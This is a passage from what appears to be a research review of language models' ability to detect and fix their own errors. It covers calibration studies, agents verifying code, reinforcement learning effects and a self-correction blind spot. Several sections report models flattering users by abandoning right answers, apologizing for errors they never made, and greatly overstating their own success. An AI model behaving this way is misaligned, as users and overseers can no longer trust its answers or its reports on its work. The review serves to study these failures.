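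Ackerman tested how well models can act on such signals when nobody asks for a verdict. He used a game based on research into animals, which can't report their confidence in words. To get as many questions right as possible, the model had to either answer each one or pass it to a teammate whose past results it had seen. A model that could use its own confidence should hand over the questions it was likely to get wrong.

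Many of the models did this to some extent. Ackerman compared their choices with whether they had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as the topic and length of the question. The highest partial correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The correlation between the choices and how widely each model had spread its probability over the possible answers was almost 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

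The models also relied on misleading cues. Several passed more often on questions that asked for a number, although they did better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone. The game differs somewhat from a self-check, because the model has to choose before it has written an answer to evaluate. It still suggests that models make limited use of their own confidence signals.

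Ackerman's other game is closer to what happens when a user complains about an answer in a new chat. Ackerman told the model that its previous answer to a question was wrong, but not what that answer had been, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said. Several models repeated their previous answers less often than after a neutral request to answer again, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

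### A check that runs before the calculation is finished

A model can sometimes compute the right answer and still fail to use it when checking a solution. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models worked solutions to simple sums and had them judge whether each was valid. Some solutions contradicted themselves, such as by stating that 5 + 8 = 13 and then concluding that Jane has 16 apples. Others made the same mistake twice, stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and concluding that she has 16 apples.

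All four models could do the sums themselves with 100% accuracy, but they had great difficulty detecting a mistake that appeared in both the sum and the conclusion. When a solution with a repeated mistake was paired with a valid one, Qwen 2.5 1.5B judged both correctly in only 12% of pairs, mostly because it called the mistaken solution valid. The figure was about 60% when the mistake appeared in only one of the two places. The researchers traced this to parts of the network they call consistency heads, which compare the digits in the sum with those in the conclusion. If the digits match, the model tends to judge the solution valid.

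The models didn't use their own arithmetic because the result came too late for the check. They compare digits in the middle layers, but the correct result becomes readable only in higher layers. Information moves up through the layers, so the result can't reach the earlier comparison. When the researchers made it available earlier by copying activations from layer 22 of Qwen back into layer 1, accuracy on the repeated mistakes rose by about 81 percentage points.

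These were tiny models judging errors that the researchers had planted, and larger models may well check sums differently. But the kind of error the tiny models missed matters for self-checks, because a model that miscalculates a sum will usually carry the wrong number through to its conclusion, so its own errors will tend to be consistent. Writing out the sum again would put the correct result into the text, where even the lowest layers could use it. This may be one reason written reasoning helps with checking.

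### From finding an error to fixing it

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% when it could revise its answers. It changed 97% of the errors it had identified and 27% of the errors it had labeled correct. In both groups, about a third of the changes produced a right answer. Per 1,000 answers, that means about 25 corrections in the first group and 15 in the second. A good part of the improvement therefore came from errors Gemma had labeled correct.

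Neither Gemma's stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes to its wrong answers would succeed (AUROC 0.52 and 0.53), and combining them with log-probability did no better. A probe on the line break reached 0.61. This is evidence that the network encodes something about whether it can fix an error, but the probe would still rank a failed change above a successful one in about two of every five pairs. The equivalent probe reached 0.68 for Qwen, and 0.86 for Gemma on the task of relating two sentences, where an answer can be wrong in fewer ways.

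Gemma's revisions are an example of intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises an answer without outside information about whether it was wrong. Early studies disagreed about whether this works, partly because some gave the model outside help. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted these studies by the source of the feedback, which in some cases included the correct answers. They also considered whether the first answer was the best the model could give, since a poor first prompt makes any second attempt look like an improvement.

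Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that the models of the time could not improve their reasoning without outside feedback. When the models tried, their accuracy fell on every benchmark, according to *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024). Tyen and colleagues then separated finding an error from fixing it, and gave their main result in the title of their 2024 paper, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*.

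Li gave each model its own guess about where a solution had gone wrong. With these hints, the share of errors fixed fell from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li reports that the hints hurt all three models tested, but DeepSeek-Chat fixed 8 of its 30 errors with them and 5 without. A wrong location can direct a model to a correct step, so the results for GPT-3.5 and Claude are compatible with Tyen's.

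Li also describes an "accuracy-correction paradox". DeepSeek was the most accurate of the three models, with 94% of its solutions right, but it fixed the smallest share of its errors (17%). Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make arithmetic mistakes that they can fix by redoing the calculation. This is plausible but hardly a paradox, since the problems a strong model still gets wrong will tend to be the ones it finds hardest. The evidence is also weak, because DeepSeek fixed only 5 of 30 errors. That is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that covers most of the plausible values for the other two models. The models also classified their own errors, which assumes an ability that the study was meant to test.

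Newer models can improve their answers on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gains on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94% without changing any right answers to wrong ones. Across the five models tested, self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

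The same procedure helped much less on expert-level multiple-choice questions, raising Haiku's score from 11% to 13.5%. Haiku corrected wrong answers on 11% of the questions but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 8.5%, so it kept fewer than a quarter of its original right answers. That looks more like answering again than finding mistakes. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, Haiku lost slightly more right answers than it gained.

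Stav and colleagues compared the revised answers with the first ones, but not with answers produced using the same amount of extra computation and no request to correct anything. Huang and colleagues had recommended that kind of comparison. Without it, a higher score may only reflect the extra computation. The SAT results are better evidence that the models checked their answers, because the models corrected many wrong answers and left nearly all the right ones alone.

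### Reasoning models and agents that test their own work

Models that reason in writing before they answer often stop partway and reconsider. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that these models have learned to act on the same kind of signal the team found in Gemma. Their earlier study found stored confidence in one reasoning model, Magistral Small, but the idea that such a signal triggers the reconsidering is still a hypothesis.

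There is more evidence about how well recent models check complete pieces of work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models working as agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer and reading the results. These agents can run a program to see whether it works, so they have much more information than a model that only rereads its answer.

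The researchers used other language models to find the point at which each agent first had a complete solution. They recreated the state of the computer at that point and ran the benchmark's official tests on it to see whether the solution was right before the agent checked it. The table gives results for four of the models and the average of all ten.

| Model | First solutions that were right | Wrong solutions caught | Accuracy of an error signal | Accuracy of a "no error" result | Caught errors repaired |
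|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 87% | 64% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 85% | 67% | 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 92% | 63% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 99% | 30% | 24% |
| Average of ten | 32% | 61% | 93% | 52% | 49% |

The agents checked their work almost every time, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to. As with Gemma, finding a sign of an error was much more informative than finding none. When an agent's checks turned up no error, its solution was right only about half the time on average. That is better than the 32% rate for first solutions, but not good enough to justify accepting the work.

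The stronger models caught a smaller share of their wrong solutions, which fits Li's suggestion that their errors are harder to find. But they were much better at repairing the ones they caught. GPT-5.5 caught and repaired about 37% of its wrong solutions (the product of the two rates), compared with about 16% for Qwen3.5-9B. So Li's paradox does not hold for these agents, at least when they can test their repairs.

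The figures for caught errors may overstate how well the agents detect their mistakes. Luo and colleagues counted an error as caught if the output of a check revealed it, even if the agent at first overlooked it. They also counted a check as passed even if it tested only a small part of the task, such as whether a file existed. An agent can therefore pass a check that doesn't test the faulty part of its solution.

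Models still improved their answers by checking and repairing them. Average accuracy rose from 32% at the first complete solution to 57% at the end of the task, and GPT-5.5's rose from 49% to 79%.

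## Does rewording the question improve detection, or only change how often the model says yes?

A sterner question may shift a model's criterion, making it more willing to call any answer wrong, without raising d′, its ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. The model then catches more of its errors but also rejects more right answers. To tell whether a new wording improves detection, researchers need to measure both rates.

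### Confidence before, during and after a task

The agents in Luo and colleagues' study could run their programs to test them. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined how well models judge code that they can read but not run. They randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changing 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task. A second copy of the same model then estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed.

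The second copy saw only the task and the existing code before the work began. During the work, it read what the first copy had done so far, and afterwards it inspected the finished change.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | A quarter through | Three quarters through | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
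| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, both before and after. Across all conditions, 62% of success estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

The drop in confidence in the middle was mostly useless for predicting failure. GPT's and Claude's estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Kaddour and colleagues mention Claude as a partial exception because the size of its drop correlated weakly with the outcome. But the correlation runs the wrong way, since Claude's estimates fell 46 points on the tasks it solved and 38 on the ones it failed. Stopping the attempts with the largest drops would have made things slightly worse. Only Gemini's estimates became better at separating success from failure, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49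 to 0.64.

Reading the finished work didn't help either. AUROC fell from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, these drops could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the clear improvement one would expect from seeing the solution. In one case, the model first gave a browser task a 45% chance of success, on the grounds that the exact name of a setting might be impossible to find without outside documentation. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

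### Asking for bugs

In another prompt, Kaddour and colleagues told the model to look for bugs and gaps in the finished work before giving its estimate.

| Model | Calibration gap, standard → bugs | AUROC, standard → bugs | Drop in estimate, solved tasks | Drop in estimate, failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
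| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

Calibration improved for all three models, but this was almost guaranteed. When a model's estimates of its own success rate are far too high, anything that lowers them will bring them closer to the truth.

The prompt lowered GPT's estimates by the same amount whether or not the solution worked, so it did not help GPT detect failures. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration without changing the prompt, by applying Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve that converts a model's estimates into realistic probabilities. This reduced the calibration gap to 0.01. The rescaled estimates would still be poor at finding failures, because rescaling keeps the tasks in the same order and so leaves the AUROC at 0.58.

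Gemini and Claude may have become better at detecting errors, since their estimates fell more on the failed tasks than on the successful ones. One failed patch added a field to a library catalogue's search. The standard reviewer described the patch as reasonable and gave it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would still leave the field out of the results and gave it 25%. But over the whole sample, neither model's extra drop on failures was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

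The bug prompt also led to longer reviews, averaging 23 steps instead of 13. If the gain is real, it may come from the extra reading rather than the change of attitude. A fairer test would run the standard reviewer for just as long.

Another way to reword the question is to split it. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report separately how confident they were in their next action and whether the user's request was missing something important. An agent should ask the user when the request is incomplete, but a single confidence rating can't distinguish that problem from doubt about the action. In a simulated household where half of the requests were incomplete, splitting the question raised the F1 score for asking at the right times by 73% over a single confidence rating. F1 combines the share of questions that were needed with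 the share of incomplete requests that prompted a question. It doesn't fully separate sensitivity from bias, since an agent that asked every time would score 0.67, but asking about a distinct problem is a plausible way to get new information.

### When the question contains a doubt

Asking "Are you sure?" can produce the opposite failure, in which a model abandons correct answers. In the FlipFlop experiment (*Are You Sure?*, 2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues had ten models answer classification questions, then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

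The table gives averages for the five challenges the researchers used. The last two columns are calculated from their figures by counting each changed answer as a verdict of "wrong". These calculated values are rough because the averages combine models that behave very differently.

| Challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers changed | Conversations with an apology | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
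| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21% | 31% | 20% | 0.29 | −0.65 |
| "Are you sure?" | 25% | 36% | 23% | 0.33 | −0.51 |
| User claims a linguistics PhD and disagrees | 44% | 58% | 58% | 0.35 | +0.02 |
| User's teacher called the answer wrong | 52% | 64% | 70% | 0.31 | +0.21 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54% | 69% | 46% | 0.38 | +0.30 |

Sensitivity was low throughout and hardly changed from one wording to another. The criterion did change, from a clear lean towards "correct" to a lean towards "wrong". A test that used only wrong answers would therefore make the last challenge look more than twice as good as the first, because it would miss that the models also abandoned far more right answers in response to the last challenge.

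Researchers call this kind of deference sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to think at the expense of accuracy. Laban and colleagues credit Perez and colleagues with first describing it, in 2022. In most early studies the user stated an opinion, whereas the FlipFlop challenges often expressed only doubt.

The wording also affected how often the models apologized. When the user mentioned a teacher, the models apologized in 70% of conversations, although their first answers were right more than two thirds of the time. Many of these apologies must have been for errors they hadn't made. Like a provoked confabulation, a false admission of this kind is a reply to a question, and its content depends more on the question than on what happened.

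A model can even admit an error without changing its answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee (2026) told small open-weight models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after each multiple-choice answer. One model, OLMo 2 7B, opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", although 59% of its answers were correct. It must therefore have conceded on at least about two thirds of its correct answers, but it changed only 20% of them, so it often conceded and then chose the same correct option again.

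### When a challenge does more harm than good

Lee gives a simple rule for whether a challenge raises or lowers accuracy. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k the share of right answers that it abandons. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

which is positive only when a is less than c/(c + k). For example, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. That puts the break-even point at 76%. Its accuracy was 66%, so the challenge helped, by 5.7 points. A model with the same two rates and an accuracy of 90% would lose about 8 points. The more often a model is right, the more a challenge puts at risk.

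The balance was much worse for two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). They switched to a wrong answer on 42% and 43% of the questions they had got right, and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of the ones they had got wrong. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares eight models from two families and finds that the two rates become equal at around 7 to 8 billion parameters. Even at equal rates, a challenge would lower the accuracy of any model that initially gets more than half the questions right.

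Larger models differ widely in how often they change their answers when challenged. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 changed 4 of its 20 right answers to wrong ones when asked "Are you sure?", while several weaker models changed none. The sample is too small to rank the models reliably. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven frontier models with counter-arguments and also found large differences, which the models' ordinary accuracy did not predict.

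Much of the disagreement between studies may come from how they word the challenge. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It compared each challenged reply with one from an identical conversation without the challenge, because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. On 240 short moral dilemmas, some models were swayed more when the user stated the opposite opinion, and others when the user merely expressed doubt. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a stated opinion, but only 5 points more often after mild doubt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Opus 5 wasn't swayed even on the dilemmas that were hardest for it to decide.

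Huang and Zhang also asked models some questions in two forms, whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. Under pressure, the models' answers shifted towards "no", even though "no" means opposite things in the two forms. So when a challenged model answers "no" to "Was your answer right?", a preference for the word "no" may be part of the reason.

These dilemmas had no agreed right answers, so changing a verdict wasn't necessarily a mistake. On arithmetic questions, which do have right answers, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

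### How much a disagreement should count

Changing an answer because someone disagrees can be reasonable. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models with an ideal reasoner that gives disagreement its proper weight (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*). Gemma 3 12B first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the same option or the other one. They measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options.

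Suppose Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Gemma is right becomes

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

In this example, Gemma should lose some confidence but keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, however, advice that disagreed with it lowered its confidence by an average of about 2.6 times as much as it should have. A drop that large would take Gemma's confidence to 0.37 in this example, so it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma had close to the proper effect (1.1 times).

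Gemma often changed its answer even when the adviser who disagreed had a stated accuracy of 50%, which on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss and so provides no information. It switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

When Gemma could see its own answer, it switched in 39% of cases of disagreement, compared with 85% when it couldn't. The same model can therefore both stick to its answers too much and over-react to criticism. The main results don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so they show that Gemma over-reacted to criticism but not how much the criticism helped it find its errors.

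### Room to reason

The strongest evidence that detection can improve comes from allowing a longer reply while keeping the wording of the challenge the same. Lee gave Qwen3-4B either 96 or 1,024 tokens to respond before it chose its final answer. On a set of science questions, the longer limit raised the share of wrong answers it corrected from 21% to 50%, while the share of right answers it abandoned stayed at 3.6%. If the extra space had only made the model more likely to change its answers, it should have abandoned more right ones too.

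On the broader MMLU test, corrections rose from 12% to 43%, while losses rose only from 8% to 14%. Lee counted a wrong answer as corrected only if the model ended on the right option, so part of the gain may come from finding better replacements rather than noticing more errors. The models were also small, and OLMo 2 gained much less than the Qwen models.

Lee also tried to stop the model from giving in. Telling it not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect when replies were short. Steering, a more direct method, adds a chosen pattern to the network's activations to push its behaviour one way. In a version of the test with no written reasoning, steering Qwen3-4B towards keeping its answers cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero. It also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. The model had become less likely to change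 its answers, whether right or wrong, but a test that counted only abandoned right answers would have made the steering look completely successful.

### What training rewards

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to be a useful assistant. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that the second stage encourages overconfidence when it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

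To illustrate their argument, suppose that on a certain kind of question, option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. Let p be the probability it gives to A. If it learns by predicting the right answers, training minimises −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7, matching how often A is right. If training instead rewards each right answer, the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. The model is then trained towards always choosing A, and its probabilities no longer reflect that A is wrong 30% of the time.

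Xie and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B in different ways on the same material, which included practice at judging answers. For open-ended questions, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and measured its confidence as the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". For classification tasks, they used the probability of the label the model chose.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration gap |
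|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78% | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Predicting right answers | 82% | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81% | 0.81 | 0.14 |

The results support only part of the theory. Reinforcement learning didn't make calibration worse, and it slightly narrowed the gap, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. But Qwen3-4B had been through the same kind of reinforcement learning before the experiment, so any harm may already have occurred. More clearly, training on right answers improved both calibration and the AUROC, and rescaling could not have improved the AUROC.

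Other experiments mostly agree that rewarding correctness does little to improve calibration, but their results differ on whether it makes calibration worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that both confidence and overconfidence rise during training on mathematics with checkable answers. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), confidence was clustered near 100% before reinforcement learning and stayed there afterwards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several reward schemes in small models and finds the most overconfidence when only correctness counts, a scheme that penalizes wrong answers equally whether the model was certain or hesitant.

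Most of this work measures token probabilities, but users usually see only what the model writes. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) also measured the confidence that models state as a percentage. They compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, asking separately about each of the four options in a multiple-choice question. The average calibration gap for stated percentages rose from 0.39 to 0.61. Since three of every four options were wrong, a gap that large means the models gave high percentages to many wrong options. But the models were already poor at stating percentages before assistant training, so that training can't be the only cause.

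Training may also contribute to the opposite failure, sycophancy. Tran reports that Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to the human preference judgements that developers use in training, because people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. A model could therefore learn to sound certain when it answers and to give way when the user objects.

How confident a model sounds can depend more on the model than on the answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) had six models match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages. In the basic version, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. The study used only three exam answers,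 chosen because they defied stereotypes, so it shows that confidence can mislead but not how often it does.

### Revising an estimate after performing

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study by Cash and colleagues that asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores on tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying sketches, then estimate them afterwards. People were overconfident too, but they typically lowered their estimates after the task, though not quite far enough. The chatbots didn't lower theirs, and some became more confident. Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got more than 14 right.

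A model can misjudge its total score and still have some idea of which answers are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) notes that the models in the same study were about as good as people, or better, at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

Before models attempted each of 1,140 short Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked them to predict whether they would solve it. All the models were overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. More capable models were not generally better at this, although successive Claude models improved.

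On longer tasks, the models gave a new estimate after every action. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. One possible reason is that Barkan's models were judging their own work while doing it, while Kaddour's were fresh copies reading an unfinished attempt they hadn't made. In both studies, Claude's later estimates during the work were no better than its first ones at separating success from failure. Several Sonnet models did improve when Barkan and colleagues asked them to reflect on the answer they had submitted.

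Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failing. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model could solve half of them and was shown the result after each attempt. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and made almost no money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective, accepting about half by the fifth contract. This raised its profits, but its AUROC did not improve.

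This shift in the criterion was useful. A model that accepts every contract breaks even on average, however good its estimates are. If it accepts 60% of the contracts it can fulfil and 40% of those it can't, it earns 10 cents per contract offered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got no better at distinguishing the tasks it could do from those it couldn't, but by declining more of them it began to profit from its limited ability to do so.

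## Why does a model catch an error in another's work and miss it in its own?

Some patients who deny a paralysis recognise it when they watch themselves on video. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, found three studies of video replay, with only four patients in total. In the first (Fotopoulou and others, 2009), one patient regained awareness immediately and permanently. In 2015, Besharati and others described two more patients who improved. They had had strokes 15 and 89 days earlier, according to Bertrand, Landeira-Fernandez and Mograbi (2016), in *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease*. The fourth patient (Allum and others, 2024) improved dramatically but later relapsed.

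Anosognosia often fades within weeks anyway, so improvement soon after a stroke may have nothing to do with the video. The video is a more likely cause when the change is immediate, as in the first case, or when the denial has already lasted about three months. It is harder to tell whether the video works because it shows patients their arm from outside or because they aren't trying to move the arm while they watch, and so can't mistake an intended movement for a real one.

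A question can change the viewpoint without a video. In a test that Beccherle and colleagues describe, the examiner asks how well the patient can tie a knot, and then how well the examiner could tie one in the patient's condition. A patient who rates the examiner's ability below their own has some information about the paralysis that the first question doesn't bring out. *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022) concludes that patients with anosognosia can keep this kind of third-person awareness. But they may not judge other people's deficits quite normally. In that study's second experiment, they judged someone posing as a patient less accurately than controls did, though the difference was not statistically significant.

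Bertrand and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Alzheimer's disease. Patients overestimated their own performance on memory and word tasks but predicted their spouses' performance accurately. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the spouses' abilities had not declined as sharply, so a patient relying on old memories would still have judged them correctly. When patients and spouses both judged a fictional person with moderate impairment, both groups overestimated that person's performance.

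### Missing one's own speech errors

People with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, can understand speech well and still miss many errors in their own speech. Mandal, Fama and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors*, studied 64 people with aphasia who named pictures. On average, they noticed 40% of their errors, although they scored over 90% on tests of understanding words and sentences. The researchers counted an error as noticed if the speaker rejected the word or tried again, but nobody had asked the speakers to point out errors, so the true figure may be higher. The comprehension tests didn't involve finding errors in anyone else's speech, so this is only indirect evidence that the speakers would have noticed another person's errors more often.

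Psychologists disagree about how speakers notice their errors. In *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, Roelofs (2020) argues that speakers run their own words, planned or spoken, through the system they use to understand other people, and compare the result with what they meant to say. In *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, Nozari (2020) argues that the process of producing a word can itself signal an error. If "cat" and "dog" are almost equally active when the speaker picks one, the small difference indicates that an error is likely. This resembles the small gap between "Sydney" and "Canberra" in a model's probabilities. Comprehension-based monitoring is more like a model rereading its answer.

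A production-based monitor would explain why patients sometimes reject a word without knowing the right one. It also implies that the same damage can cause an error and make it harder to notice. When the links between meanings and words are weak, a patient picks more wrong words, and how closely the candidate words compete becomes a poorer guide to which choices are wrong. Nozari reports that among 29 people with aphasia, the estimated strength of these links predicted how many errors of meaning they noticed, but their comprehension scores did not.

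Roelofs points to a study of 48 patients that did find a relation with comprehension. He also argues that good comprehension isn't enough, because brain damage can disrupt the comparison between what a speaker said and what they meant. One patient understood speech well but monitored his own poorly, and therapy improved his monitoring but not his naming. Mandal and colleagues' results partly support each side. Word comprehension predicted how well patients noticed errors of meaning, but fluency and executive control predicted how well they noticed errors of sound. There may well be more than one monitor, as Nozari suggests.

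### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest case, the planted answer to 1 + 1 was 3. The model explained that this was wrong when it appeared in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting the error when it appeared in its own reply.

Tsui measures the difference with a ratio:

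blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Accuracy is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right answer despite the error. A blind spot of 0 means the error's location makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from errors in its own turn. (If it never recovers from errors in the user's turn either, Tsui sets the value to 0.) On one set of school mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.4% when the error was in the user's turn and 65.5% when it was in the model's own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 0.33.

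The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that did not write out private reasoning before answering. The table gives their average accuracy on three sets of problems.

| Where the error was | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| Model's turn | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

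Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The word contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors.

Unlike in a self-check, nobody in the experiment asks the model to check anything. An error in the user's message comes just before the model is due to respond, while an error in its own turn comes where a finished answer would often end. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role label from that of the position in the conversation. "Wait" also suggests that something is wrong, much as "Are you sure?" does. Because the main tests planted only wrong answers, they don't show how many right answers it would cause the model to change to wrong ones.

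Tsui also looked for this difference in the activations of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's own turn and once with it in the user's, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a direction in the network's activations that distinguishes the two cases. He then shifted the activations along that direction to make an error in the model's own turn look more like one in the user's. On the school mathematics problems, this raised Llama's accuracy from 2% to 31%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 3%. Accuracy was 65% when the error really was in the user's turn, so the shift closed a little under half of the gap. At the strongest setting, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to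 someone else's message.

"Wait" seems to work through a different mechanism, because it barely moved the activations in this direction. A model may have learned from ordinary text that people who write "wait" usually go on to reconsider.

### Learning from finished answers

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. People who write these examples normally leave out their false starts. In five common collections, the typical answer contained no words like "wait" or "hold on" that might introduce a correction. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per example. A model trained mainly on polished answers gets plenty of practice at responding to other people's mistakes but very little at stopping to correct its own.

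To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning collection, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematical errors even though over 98% of the examples came from other subjects, so it had probably learned to correct itself in general. The 76.0% figure slightly overstates the improvement, because the trained model also got worse at correcting errors in the user's turn. But most of the change came from better correction of its own errors. On school mathematics, its accuracy on errors in its own turn rose from 2% to 36%, while its accuracy on errors in the user's turn fell from 65% to 56%.

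Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B can run with or without written reasoning. Its average accuracy on errors in its own turn was 84% with reasoning and 12% without. Adding "Wait" when it ran without reasoning raised its accuracy to 87%. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so they may have a much smaller blind spot than the models in the main test.

### Changing the label

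Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to a real self-check by always asking the model to audit its reasoning. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's reasoning and kept only problems on which it then continued for two turns without correcting the claim. In the basic condition, they only asked for the audit. In the other conditions, they first repeated the claim, character for character, as a user's message, the output of a tool, or a block of "memory" in a system message.

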